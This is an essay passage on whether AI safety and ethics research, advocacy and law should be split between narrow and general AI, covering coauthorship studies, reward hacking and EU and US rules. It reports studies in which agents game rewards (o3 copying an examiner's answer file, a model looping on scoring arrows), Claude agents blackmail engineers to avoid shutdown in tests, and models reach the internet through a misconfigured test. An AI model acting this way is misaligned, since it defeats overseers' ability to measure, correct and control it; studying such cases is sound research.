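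Kyle's change separated crime and security from fairness. If criminals use a language model to defraud pensioners, the institute will study it, but bias in the same model is now mainly a matter for another part of the department. The boundary between narrow and general AI did not move. The institute's remit was advanced AI in 2023 and still is, so it has never covered a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match.

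## Whether research should be divided along this line

A minister can change an institute's remit in a day, but researchers divide more slowly, through their choices of coauthors, conferences and problems. If researchers who work on general systems rarely meet those who work on narrow ones, a method that one group discovers may take years to reach the other. Nobody seems to have measured this division directly. The best figures are for the related but different split between AI safety and AI ethics.

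### How often safety and ethics researchers work together

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". Many of these papers were irrelevant, so they used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms and 2,959 only ethics terms. The other 609 contained both and were counted as mixed.

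They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the collection. They measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two safety authors or two ethics authors. It was 83.1 per cent. If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been roughly 50 per cent, because the two groups are similar in size.

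Roytburg and Miller tested this result against chance. They shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors without changing the network. In a separate test, they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of co-authors the same. They repeated each procedure 1,000 times, and the real network was more divided than nearly all the randomized versions.

The division is therefore real, but the 83.1 per cent covers less of the network than it seems. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51 per cent count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' collaborations stay within their own group. The 83.1 per cent is consistent with these two figures only if its calculation leaves out every link to a mixed author. It therefore describes collaborations among people who have published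 on only one side, who are a minority of the authors with two or more papers.

However, the share of people who really work in both fields is probably lower than 51 per cent, though the published figures do not show by how much. Someone with ten papers on jailbreaking would count as mixed if one abstract mentioned misinformation. The lists also separate closely related terms, with "AI transparency" under safety and "transparency" under ethics.

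The links between the two groups look fragile because they depend on a few prolific authors, but so does the whole network. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. The figure is still 86.4 per cent when the field labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the two fields. The paper's abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the links to 5 per cent of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.

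The distances between authors suggest that safety researchers form a fairly close group and ethics researchers a loose one. A chain of at most five links connects 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety authors, but only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics authors. For pairs with one author from each field, the figure is 16.9 per cent, which is lower than the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. Even so, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

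Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research first appears and some of it is never published elsewhere. People who publish only there may have few ties to ethics conferences, in which case the true gap is wider than the measured one.

These figures compare ethics research with safety research, not work on general AI with work on narrow AI. A paper on racial stereotypes in a chatbot counts as ethics research although the chatbot is a general-purpose system, and a paper on helping an image classifier cope with fog counts as safety research although the classifier is narrow. To compare work on general and narrow AI, someone would have to label each paper by the system it studied.

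### Safety research on ordinary systems

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh come closer to doing this in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two scholarly databases, followed the references of 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers, which they sorted by the type of risk each addressed. The largest of their eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier unreliable. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", including agents that modify their own code, and contained the papers on existential risk from superintelligent AI.

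Much of what these researchers call safety therefore resembles ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare it to work on the reliability of aircraft and nuclear plants, and argue that people who doubt predictions of extinction should feel welcome in the field.

The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research concerns ordinary systems, but it does not show how the safety community divides its time today. Its search terms favoured research on ordinary systems. It covered words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a great deal of routine work on classifiers, although the review excluded papers that did not mention a need for safe AI. It also left out most preprints and all discussions on online forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction do much of their writing. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of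 the research on language-model agents.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review also provides little evidence about particular narrow systems in use, because they excluded papers that applied only to one specialised field. A study of a single benefits program, for example, would probably not have qualified.

### One problem in two kinds of system

If narrow and general systems fail in similar ways, that is a good reason to study them together. The most promising example arises because developers can rarely measure what people want, so they train the system on something they can measure instead. The system may then do well on that measure and badly on any other.

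*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this reward hacking and lists it among five research problems. The other four are avoiding side effects, supervising work that takes a lot of effort to check, exploring safely, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices. If the robot earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it may close its eyes. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, because cleaning an office well usually takes a lot of bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The second case illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

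A recommender system that learns from clicks is a narrow system with this problem. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) compared a neutral ranking of news with a personalised one that rewarded engagement. The personalised ranking raised clicks on extreme content by about 20 per cent among both left-leaning and right-leaning users, which made extreme articles better recommendations as measured by clicks.

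Recommenders also learn from how people respond to them, which can magnify a small change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on a platform that shows the average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign altered the ranking of at most one video in 400. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2 per cent and night-time use by nearly 15 per cent, and some of the effect on engagement lasted several weeks. The size of the effect suggests that the recommender had adapted. More viewing at night would count as a success for a system that maximises viewing time, even though some of the viewers would probably have preferred to sleep.

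The same problem occurs in language-model agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made text versions of simple grid games that researchers had designed in 2017 to test the safety of narrow learning agents. In one game, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a circuit and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini earned points by stepping onto an arrow and back again, and continued even after noting that it was going back and forth.

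Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the game with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For the two largest models, the visible reward rose to about 22 points. The score for completing laps, which the models never saw, ended near zero out of a possible 50 or so.

The untrained models failed partly because the instructions did not state the aim. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A stronger reasoning model scored 48 without being told, so a capable enough model could work out the aim from the grid.

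Realistic office and programming tasks give agents more ways to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models jobs such as searching a long service log for particular records. Doing this honestly took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the files in its workspace, found one that contained the examiner's answers, and copied them in two steps. Depending on the model, between zero and 13.9 per cent of attempts involved an exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the rate of zero, but it made only a few dozen attempts, which is enough to suggest that it rarely cheats but not that it never does.

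### What carries over and what does not

A researcher who has learned to diagnose the fault in one system will know to look for it in another. In every case, researchers found it by comparing what the system was trained to achieve with a separate measure of what people wanted. Çağatan and Zhao used a hidden score as that measure. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the American health software's predictions of cost with how ill the patients were.

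The remedies carry over less well. The developer of the health software could reduce the bias by choosing a better target, and a video platform can similarly give less weight to clicks. An agent with access to files and tools, however, may interfere with the measurement itself, whatever the target is. Thaman therefore locked down the test environment, for instance by removing access to the examiner's files. These restrictions cut exploits by 88 per cent without reducing the number of tasks the models completed. They would do nothing for a recommender, which can only rank videos.

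Fixes for simple learning agents can fail on language models. A simple agent often settles on a poor strategy because it has too little experience, and a standard remedy is to make it explore more. Çağatan and Zhao found that their models instead settled too early because they were competent enough to spot an easy reward at once, so they never discovered the better strategy. Extra randomness, prompts to explore, a longer record of past moves and more detailed feedback all failed to solve this.

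Old tests can also mislead. One of the grid games checks whether an agent accepts being switched off. The large language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect. A researcher who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model was safe to interrupt.

Amodei and colleagues expected some of these differences. They thought that engineers could usually correct the problem in simple systems, such as one that places advertisements, after losing some revenue. They predicted that the problem would become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, and that an agent that had found an easy reward would tend to keep exploiting it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports this last prediction. Three of the five models it tested began cheating at games after some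 trial and error, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. Recommenders have no close equivalent to the point at which these models discovered how to cheat.

Research on recommenders is difficult in its own way because millions of users change their behaviour in response to the system. Researchers can't reproduce that by running an agent alone in a sandbox. They need field experiments and someone who understands why people watch videos late at night.

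### Failures outside the machine

Organisations and users also contribute to accidents, which a technical account of targets and rewards can miss. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real incidents. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its human supervisor was looking at a phone. Uber had a way to check on its operators, but managers rarely used it, and official investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have taken over from the software at any time but had come to rely on it too much.

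Their other main case was IBM's Watson, a cancer adviser that cost a Houston hospital $62 million. Privacy law blocked access to patients' records, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and published studies. Its advice was often too general to help doctors, and it could not adjust when they changed how they treated lung cancer because of a trial of 55 patients, only four of whom had the disease.

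Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases, so they cannot show how often the organisation is at fault. But their argument applies beyond narrow systems. An engineer who has approved an AI agent's code 200 times without finding an error may pay as little attention as the Tesla driver did. Anthropic's models reached the internet because people had misconfigured a test. The researchers who met in Singapore excluded self-driving cars from their priorities for general-purpose AI. It is reasonable to exclude the engineering of cars, but they should not exclude what crash investigators have learned about inattentive supervisors.

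### Whether safety methods survive stronger systems

People who put general AI first may accept all this and still doubt that work on today's systems will help with much more powerful ones. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out how the two might be connected. They use "existential safety" to mean protection from human extinction, and make three claims:

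1. Present AI systems are too limited to pose an existential risk.
2. Present systems have safety problems, and solutions that also work for more powerful systems could improve existential safety.
3. Present systems also raise ethical problems, such as unfairness and lack of accountability, which could become matters of existential safety if AI gained much more influence over the world.

The first claim was easier to defend in 2020 than it is now that companies have had trouble containing their own models. The third claim depends on both AI technology and how governments and companies use it. If officials cannot explain or correct a program that decides benefits, they will be in a much worse position when similar software runs a country's food supply.

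Critch and Krueger qualify the second claim by warning that a method that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. Their example is the advice to turn a machine off when it malfunctions, which works for simple machines but fails if society depends too heavily on the system or if the system acts to prevent the shutdown. They add that better tools for understanding AI could let engineers build more complex systems, which they might be unable to understand with those tools.

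They also argue that AI could cause extinction without ever becoming fully general. They are therefore concerned with the boundary between weaker and more powerful systems. A method that works on a weaker system can fail on a more powerful one, even if both are language models.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations. This training was enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for agents that could use tools. In fictional test scenarios, some of those agents blackmailed engineers to avoid being switched off.

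Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, set in situations similar to the tests, of an AI declining to do something unethical in pursuit of its goal. This reduced harmful behaviour in the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Yet a good score on such tests could still create the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger feared. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail after training of this kind, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

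A less direct method worked better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which it advised people on their own ethical dilemmas. This improved the test results as much as the direct training did, using about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

OpenAI has more encouraging evidence. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. It did better on 44 of 53 tests than a model given the same amount of other training. In another experiment, the training conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking.

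That result came from training a general model on a narrow subject. The model could connect honesty about a drug's side effects with honesty about a computer program because it had already learned about both. The result is therefore not evidence that safety work on narrow systems transfers to general ones. Training a separate medical classifier to admit uncertainty, for example, would not make any chatbot more honest.

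Other experiments suggest that this kind of transfer is hard to control. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when models learn to game rewards.

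Together, the experiments support both the hope and the warning in the second claim. Safety training can carry over to situations its designers never included, but it can also fail when a chatbot is merely given tools. Most of this evidence comes from companies studying their own models, and none of it shows what would happen in a far more capable system.

### Which research to separate and which to join

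The first argument for separate fields is that the two kinds of work use different evidence. Investigators of the Dutch benefits scandal relied on official documents, complaints and parents' accounts. Researchers who study agents can run the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail. A reviewer trained in one kind of work may therefore misjudge the other.

Access to the systems matters too. Kutasov and colleagues could retrain Claude because most of them work for the company that makes it. Çağatan and Zhao used small open models for their training experiments, since the cost and secrecy of leading models make such work impractical for outsiders. But narrow systems can be just as closed. The video experiment needed the platform's cooperation, and the Dutch benefits office misled its regulator. Access is therefore a good reason to organise research by who owns a system, but not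 by how general it is.

Roytburg and Miller want much more joint work, including conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and shared tests that check whether a model treats groups fairly while resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. Such a test makes more sense for a chatbot than for a benefits model that nobody can talk to, because a chatbot's filter for dangerous requests might also block harmless ones from people who write in a particular dialect. Compulsory co-authorship could also produce papers to which one author contributed very little.

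Their third proposal, to combine methods, is the most useful. Auditors could look for discrimination with the tools safety researchers have developed to examine the inside of a neural network. In return, ethics researchers could show safety researchers how to involve the public in deciding which values a system should follow. Some audits don't need advanced tools, however. An auditor of the Dutch model needed only permission to read its list of risk factors.

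Some faults in general-purpose models concern both fields. The safety researcher Owain Evans, whose work Qureshi summarises, found that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. An ethics researcher would call this a biased product that could cost people money, while a safety researcher would worry that the model has a hidden loyalty to its maker. Both would need the same experiments to study it.

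The table suggests an arrangement for several kinds of research.

| Research task | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding gaps between a system's target and what people want | Joint | The same comparison works for health software, recommenders and agents |
| Investigating accidents | Joint | People ignore procedures and trust machines too much whatever the system |
| Looking for hidden biases in language models | Joint | Both fields need the same models and experiments |
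| Checking a benefits or policing tool for discrimination | Separate, by area of use | The work requires knowledge of the law, the records and the people affected |
| Measuring how recommenders change users' behaviour | Separate, by platform | The work requires field experiments with real users |
| Stopping agents from tampering with tests or escaping oversight | Separate, for general systems | The work requires capable agents and secure places to test them |
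| Testing whether safety training survives in stronger models | Separate, for general systems | The work requires several generations of models and the ability to retrain them |

Only the last two tasks require dividing research into general and narrow AI. The specialists who do them should still read the accident reports, and a few people who know both areas well could probably share more knowledge between the two fields than a large joint programme would.

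Funders can also ask for better evidence that work on present systems will help make later ones safe, as applicants often say it will. A grant could pay applicants to test the finished method on a stronger model, or a different kind of system, that they did not use to develop it. This would cost more and some methods would fail, but a failure does less harm in a laboratory than after a company has come to rely on the method.

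## Whether advocacy and law should be divided along this line

Two research teams can work on different problems without interfering with each other. This is harder for campaigners, because a parliament may pass only one large law on AI in several years. Groups that want different things from that law have to decide whether to campaign together.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

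*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggests that people worried about near-term AI risks and people worried about long-term ones use what constitutional law calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same rule for different reasons and leave the argument about reasons for later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example. Stix and Maas think this approach works best when a practical problem is urgent and nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon.

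They name four promising subjects: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities shape what citizens see and believe. On the last subject, one campaigner may object to surveillance today, while another may fear that a government could use the same technology to make its values permanent. Both could support a law that held the technology's owners accountable.

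Stix and Maas also cite three historical cases to support unity. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public, and a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field. Three chosen cases can show that unity sometimes helps, but not how much. The American and Soviet governments, for instance, had their own reasons for signing the missile treaty.

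Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreements have weaknesses. Allies who have never compared their reasons don't know when they will disagree. For example, a group worried about discrimination and a group worried about extinction might both demand audits, then split when ministers offer audits of only the ten largest models. An early deal can also end a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. The worst outcome is agreement on a principle so vague that it commits nobody to anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas therefore want allies to agree on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They accept that some measures will matter to only one group.

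### Whether the same measures would prevent both kinds of harm

A more ambitious argument for joint campaigns is that fixing current problems also helps to prevent extinction. The AI researchers Brauner and Chan, who both helped to collect signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction, make this case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They argue that present and future harms have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to build systems that reliably behave as intended, which Brauner and Chan illustrate with the American health score that passed over Black patients. Another is that competition and weak accountability lead organisations to adopt AI too quickly, as the Dutch tax authority did.

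Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and the study of social effects. The Dutch benefits model needed very little computing power, so a government that monitored large computing projects would have missed it. Human oversight would have helped the parents only if the tax authority had told its reviewers why a family's score was high.

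Auditors could have caught the use of citizenship. But Brauner and Chan mainly describe audits of AI laboratories, and a law that covered only laboratories would not have applied to a benefits office. Amnesty International's proposed ban on nationality in risk scores would not address loss of control. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Audits can serve both kinds of work, provided the allies insist on a law that covers public agencies as well as AI companies.

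### Risk estimates and the politics of risk

Some of the hostility between the groups is about motives, and a well-chosen measure won't remove it. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics of discussing it. For example, a critic's claim that talk of extinction helps technology companies avoid regulation is about politics, and it could be true even if the risk of extinction were high.

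To assess the risks, Sætra and Danaher recommend a risk matrix, a chart that company risk managers use to plot how likely each event is against how much damage it would do. They tentatively rate discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact than extinction, and runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. The two sides might agree, for example, to acknowledge the risk of extinction but tolerate it for now. They might also find that regulators have enough time for both risks.

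Sætra and Danaher doubt that everyone will accept this. They report Emily Bender's view that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. They also note that some people regard any attempt to measure risk objectively as political. That objection has some merit, because a chart with a single scale for impact will always put extinction above a wrongful arrest, so choosing the scale settles part of the argument.

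But people who would never fill in a matrix together can still support the same bill. Others need less persuading, such as Loi and colleagues, who reject AGI as the sole focus but take long-term risks seriously. Each organisation also does not need to cover everything. A discrimination charity can back an audit law without having a policy on superintelligence. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* calls for the field as a whole to broaden its work but leaves individual groups free to specialise.

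### What moves the public

Campaigners also have to decide which harms to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared warnings of extinction with messages about more familiar problems. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

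Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The low score for mental health came largely from one message, in which a speaker said that an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

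The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper also recommends campaigning on relationships, which was not one of the six themes. That advice comes from the Seismic Foundation's earlier survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60 per cent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs.

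Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want laws against catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to fail. But they had a strategy to defend, and they chose the messages themselves.

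The method limits the result more than these ties do. Because people had to choose a best and a worst message each time, some theme had to come last, even if every message would have persuaded them. The survey also recorded what people said would move them rather than what they did. The focus groups are a problem for the winning theme, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test took place before AI models broke into real companies' systems in 2026, and a warning about loss of control that described those events might do better.

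Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that headlines about extinction don't make people care less about present harms. But Trippenbach and colleagues' survey suggests that such warnings are a poor way to recruit campaigners.

The survey gives no reason to divide campaigns between narrow and general AI. Many of the popular concerns are about general-purpose systems, such as chatbots that befriend children and models that do office work. Inequality, the theme closest to the Dutch scandal, scored poorly. A campaign that followed only these results would neglect both people wrongly accused because of a risk score and the danger of extinction.

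Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing, audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, which could later help against catastrophes. They admit that politicians may stop at age limits for chatbots. Campaigners also have to be honest with their recruits. Parents who sign a petition about chatbots have not agreed to a cap on computing power, and may feel used if organisers present their signatures as support for one.

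### Two sets of rules in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how a legislature can deal with several kinds of risk in one law. Its rules for AI systems depend mainly on what the system is for, and it has a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated systems by risk. The Council and the European Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline last updated in October 2026.

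The European Commission's *AI Act* summarises the rules for systems, which distinguish four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of people. It puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing loan applicants. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, and most have no new duties.

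The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The makers of such models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against hackers, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

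The threshold is useful because a company can estimate how much computation a model will take before it finishes training. But computation doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. The Commission can add smaller models to the list, and companies can argue that a larger one doesn't belong there. As developers learn to get more ability from each operation, the fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

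A bigger gap is that a narrow tool for designing proteins or viruses could escape both the Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for high-risk systems, even if it might help someone start a pandemic. The Commission's guidelines test whether a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Most biological design tools would fail that test, even though the *International AI Safety Report* counted AlphaFold-3 as general-purpose. Designing molecules isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses either, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

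### A hiring tool under both sets of rules

If a small software firm uses another company's large language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool is high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk systems, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes those meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". According to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, meet data quality standards, write technical documentation and make sure the tool keeps logs.

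The language model's maker has its own duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, points out that the model and the system can come from different companies, with obligations at both levels. If the software firm adjusts the model for recruitment, it usually won't take over the model maker's duties. Under the Commission's guidance, it takes them over only if the adjustment uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training.

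If the firm instead trained a ranking program from scratch on old CVs, the program would still be high-risk. An applicant it wrongly marked down would have the same protection as one marked down by the language model. The safety report covered only the language model, but a law based on how a system is used avoids the odd result of treating these two applicants differently.

Small changes in the task can matter more than the model. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of software that schedules interviews, which is exempt because it performs a "narrow procedural task". It would still be exempt if it ran on the most capable language model, because "narrow" describes the software's part in the hiring process. Software that files CVs in a searchable database is also exempt. An app that helps an applicant rewrite a CV falls outside the high-risk category altogether, because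 the applicant controls it. A background checker that gives applicants risk scores can't be exempt, because it profiles people.

An employer might also skip the software firm and set up a general chatbot to rank applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on its provider's duties. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give the employer enough access to test the system. But the maker does not have to do this if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. An employer who ignored that statement could have little of the information needed to fulfil the provider's duties.

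A chatbot's intended purpose can also be unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that purpose and risk level are harder to determine for general-purpose and agentic systems. If a manager pastes three CVs into a chatbot and asks which applicant looks best, the chatbot does the same job as the ranking tool, although nobody has built or relabelled a system for that purpose.

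The table follows several versions of the tool. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, the Office also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model.

| Version | Rules for general-purpose models | Rules for high-risk systems | Supervisor of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking program trained from scratch on old CVs | Do not apply | Apply to the program's maker | National authority |
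| Ranking tool built on another company's language model | Apply to the model's maker | Apply to the tool's maker | National authority |
| Ranking tool sold by the language model's own maker | Apply to that company | Apply to that company | AI Office, with exceptions |
| General chatbot that an employer converts into a ranking tool | Apply to the model's maker | Apply to the employer | National authority |
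| Interview scheduler built on another company's language model | Apply to the model's maker | Exempt, but the scheduler's maker must record why | National authority |

This arrangement gives each duty to someone who can carry it out. Only the model's maker can retrain the model, while the tool's maker knows how the scores affect applicants. That is a better reason for two sets of rules than the belief that one kind of AI is more dangerous.

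### Which European rules apply now

So far, the Act's only rules that apply to the hiring tool are those for general-purpose models. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the makers of these models since August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were also due to start then, but the 2026 amendments moved them to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. Discrimination and data protection law already cover a biased ranking tool, but its maker does not yet have the Act's high-risk duties.

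Someone who believes that general AI distracts lawmakers from present harms could point to this order, but in the amending law the European Union attributes it to delays. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to oversee the systems. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard under the Act only in October 2026.

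That explanation is believable but incomplete, because standards for general-purpose models are even further behind. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026 and relies on a code of practice in the meantime. Legislators therefore accepted a temporary substitute for models but a delay for hiring tools, so job applicants must wait an extra 16 months for the hiring rules. One likely reason is that a few large companies make most of the leading models, whereas the hiring rules will affect many small firms.

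### Separate laws in the United States

American states have mostly regulated powerful models and everyday uses of AI in separate laws. California first tried to regulate the most powerful models in 2024 with the bill SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

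Governor Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it left out smaller, specialised models. He also complained that its rules didn't depend on whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, a test close to the one in the European rules for AI systems. He was right that a large training run is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. That is a reason to add rules for dangerous small models, but it doesn't show that the largest ones need none.

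A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the largest models that uses the same 10^26 threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law has been in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. It relies mainly on disclosure, so the burden on companies probably mattered to Newsom at least as much as the choice of models.

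New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

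These laws would do little for a rejected job applicant in Chicago. They may cover the company that made the language model, but they mainly address catastrophe and don't cover a small firm's ranking tool. The applicant has to rely on discrimination law and narrower statutes. One example is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which regulates AI in job interviews. Stix and Maas list it among the policies that followed public concern about discrimination, opacity and surveillance.

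Separate laws are easier to pass, since supporters of a rule on job interviews don't have to wait for agreement about the risk of extinction. But they may leave nobody responsible for the connection between the model and the tool. The state laws on frontier models have no close equivalent to the European rule that a chatbot's maker must tell a new provider about known failures.

Congress has also concentrated on the most powerful models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), its members had made three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

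The bills differ in how strictly they would regulate AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

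### Allowing narrow tools and halting general AI

Some campaigners want to stop the development of general AI, not only slow it. Under their proposals, what companies may build would depend mainly on the kind of system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people can get most of the benefits of AI from powerful tools and should not build AGI. He uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence", a system that is highly capable, highly general and highly autonomous at once.

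Under this definition, the ban would not cover AlphaFold, which is neither general nor autonomous, or a self-driving car, which is capable and autonomous but does only one job. Aguirre would track the computing power that companies use and cap it at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. Systems that combine more of the three properties would face tougher safety requirements, and developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

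This is a better test than generality alone, because the risk of losing control also depends on autonomy. But it is harder to apply now than when Aguirre wrote, because the leading agents of late 2026 arguably have all three properties. Regulators might have to withdraw products that people already use, or explain why those products narrowly fail to meet the test.

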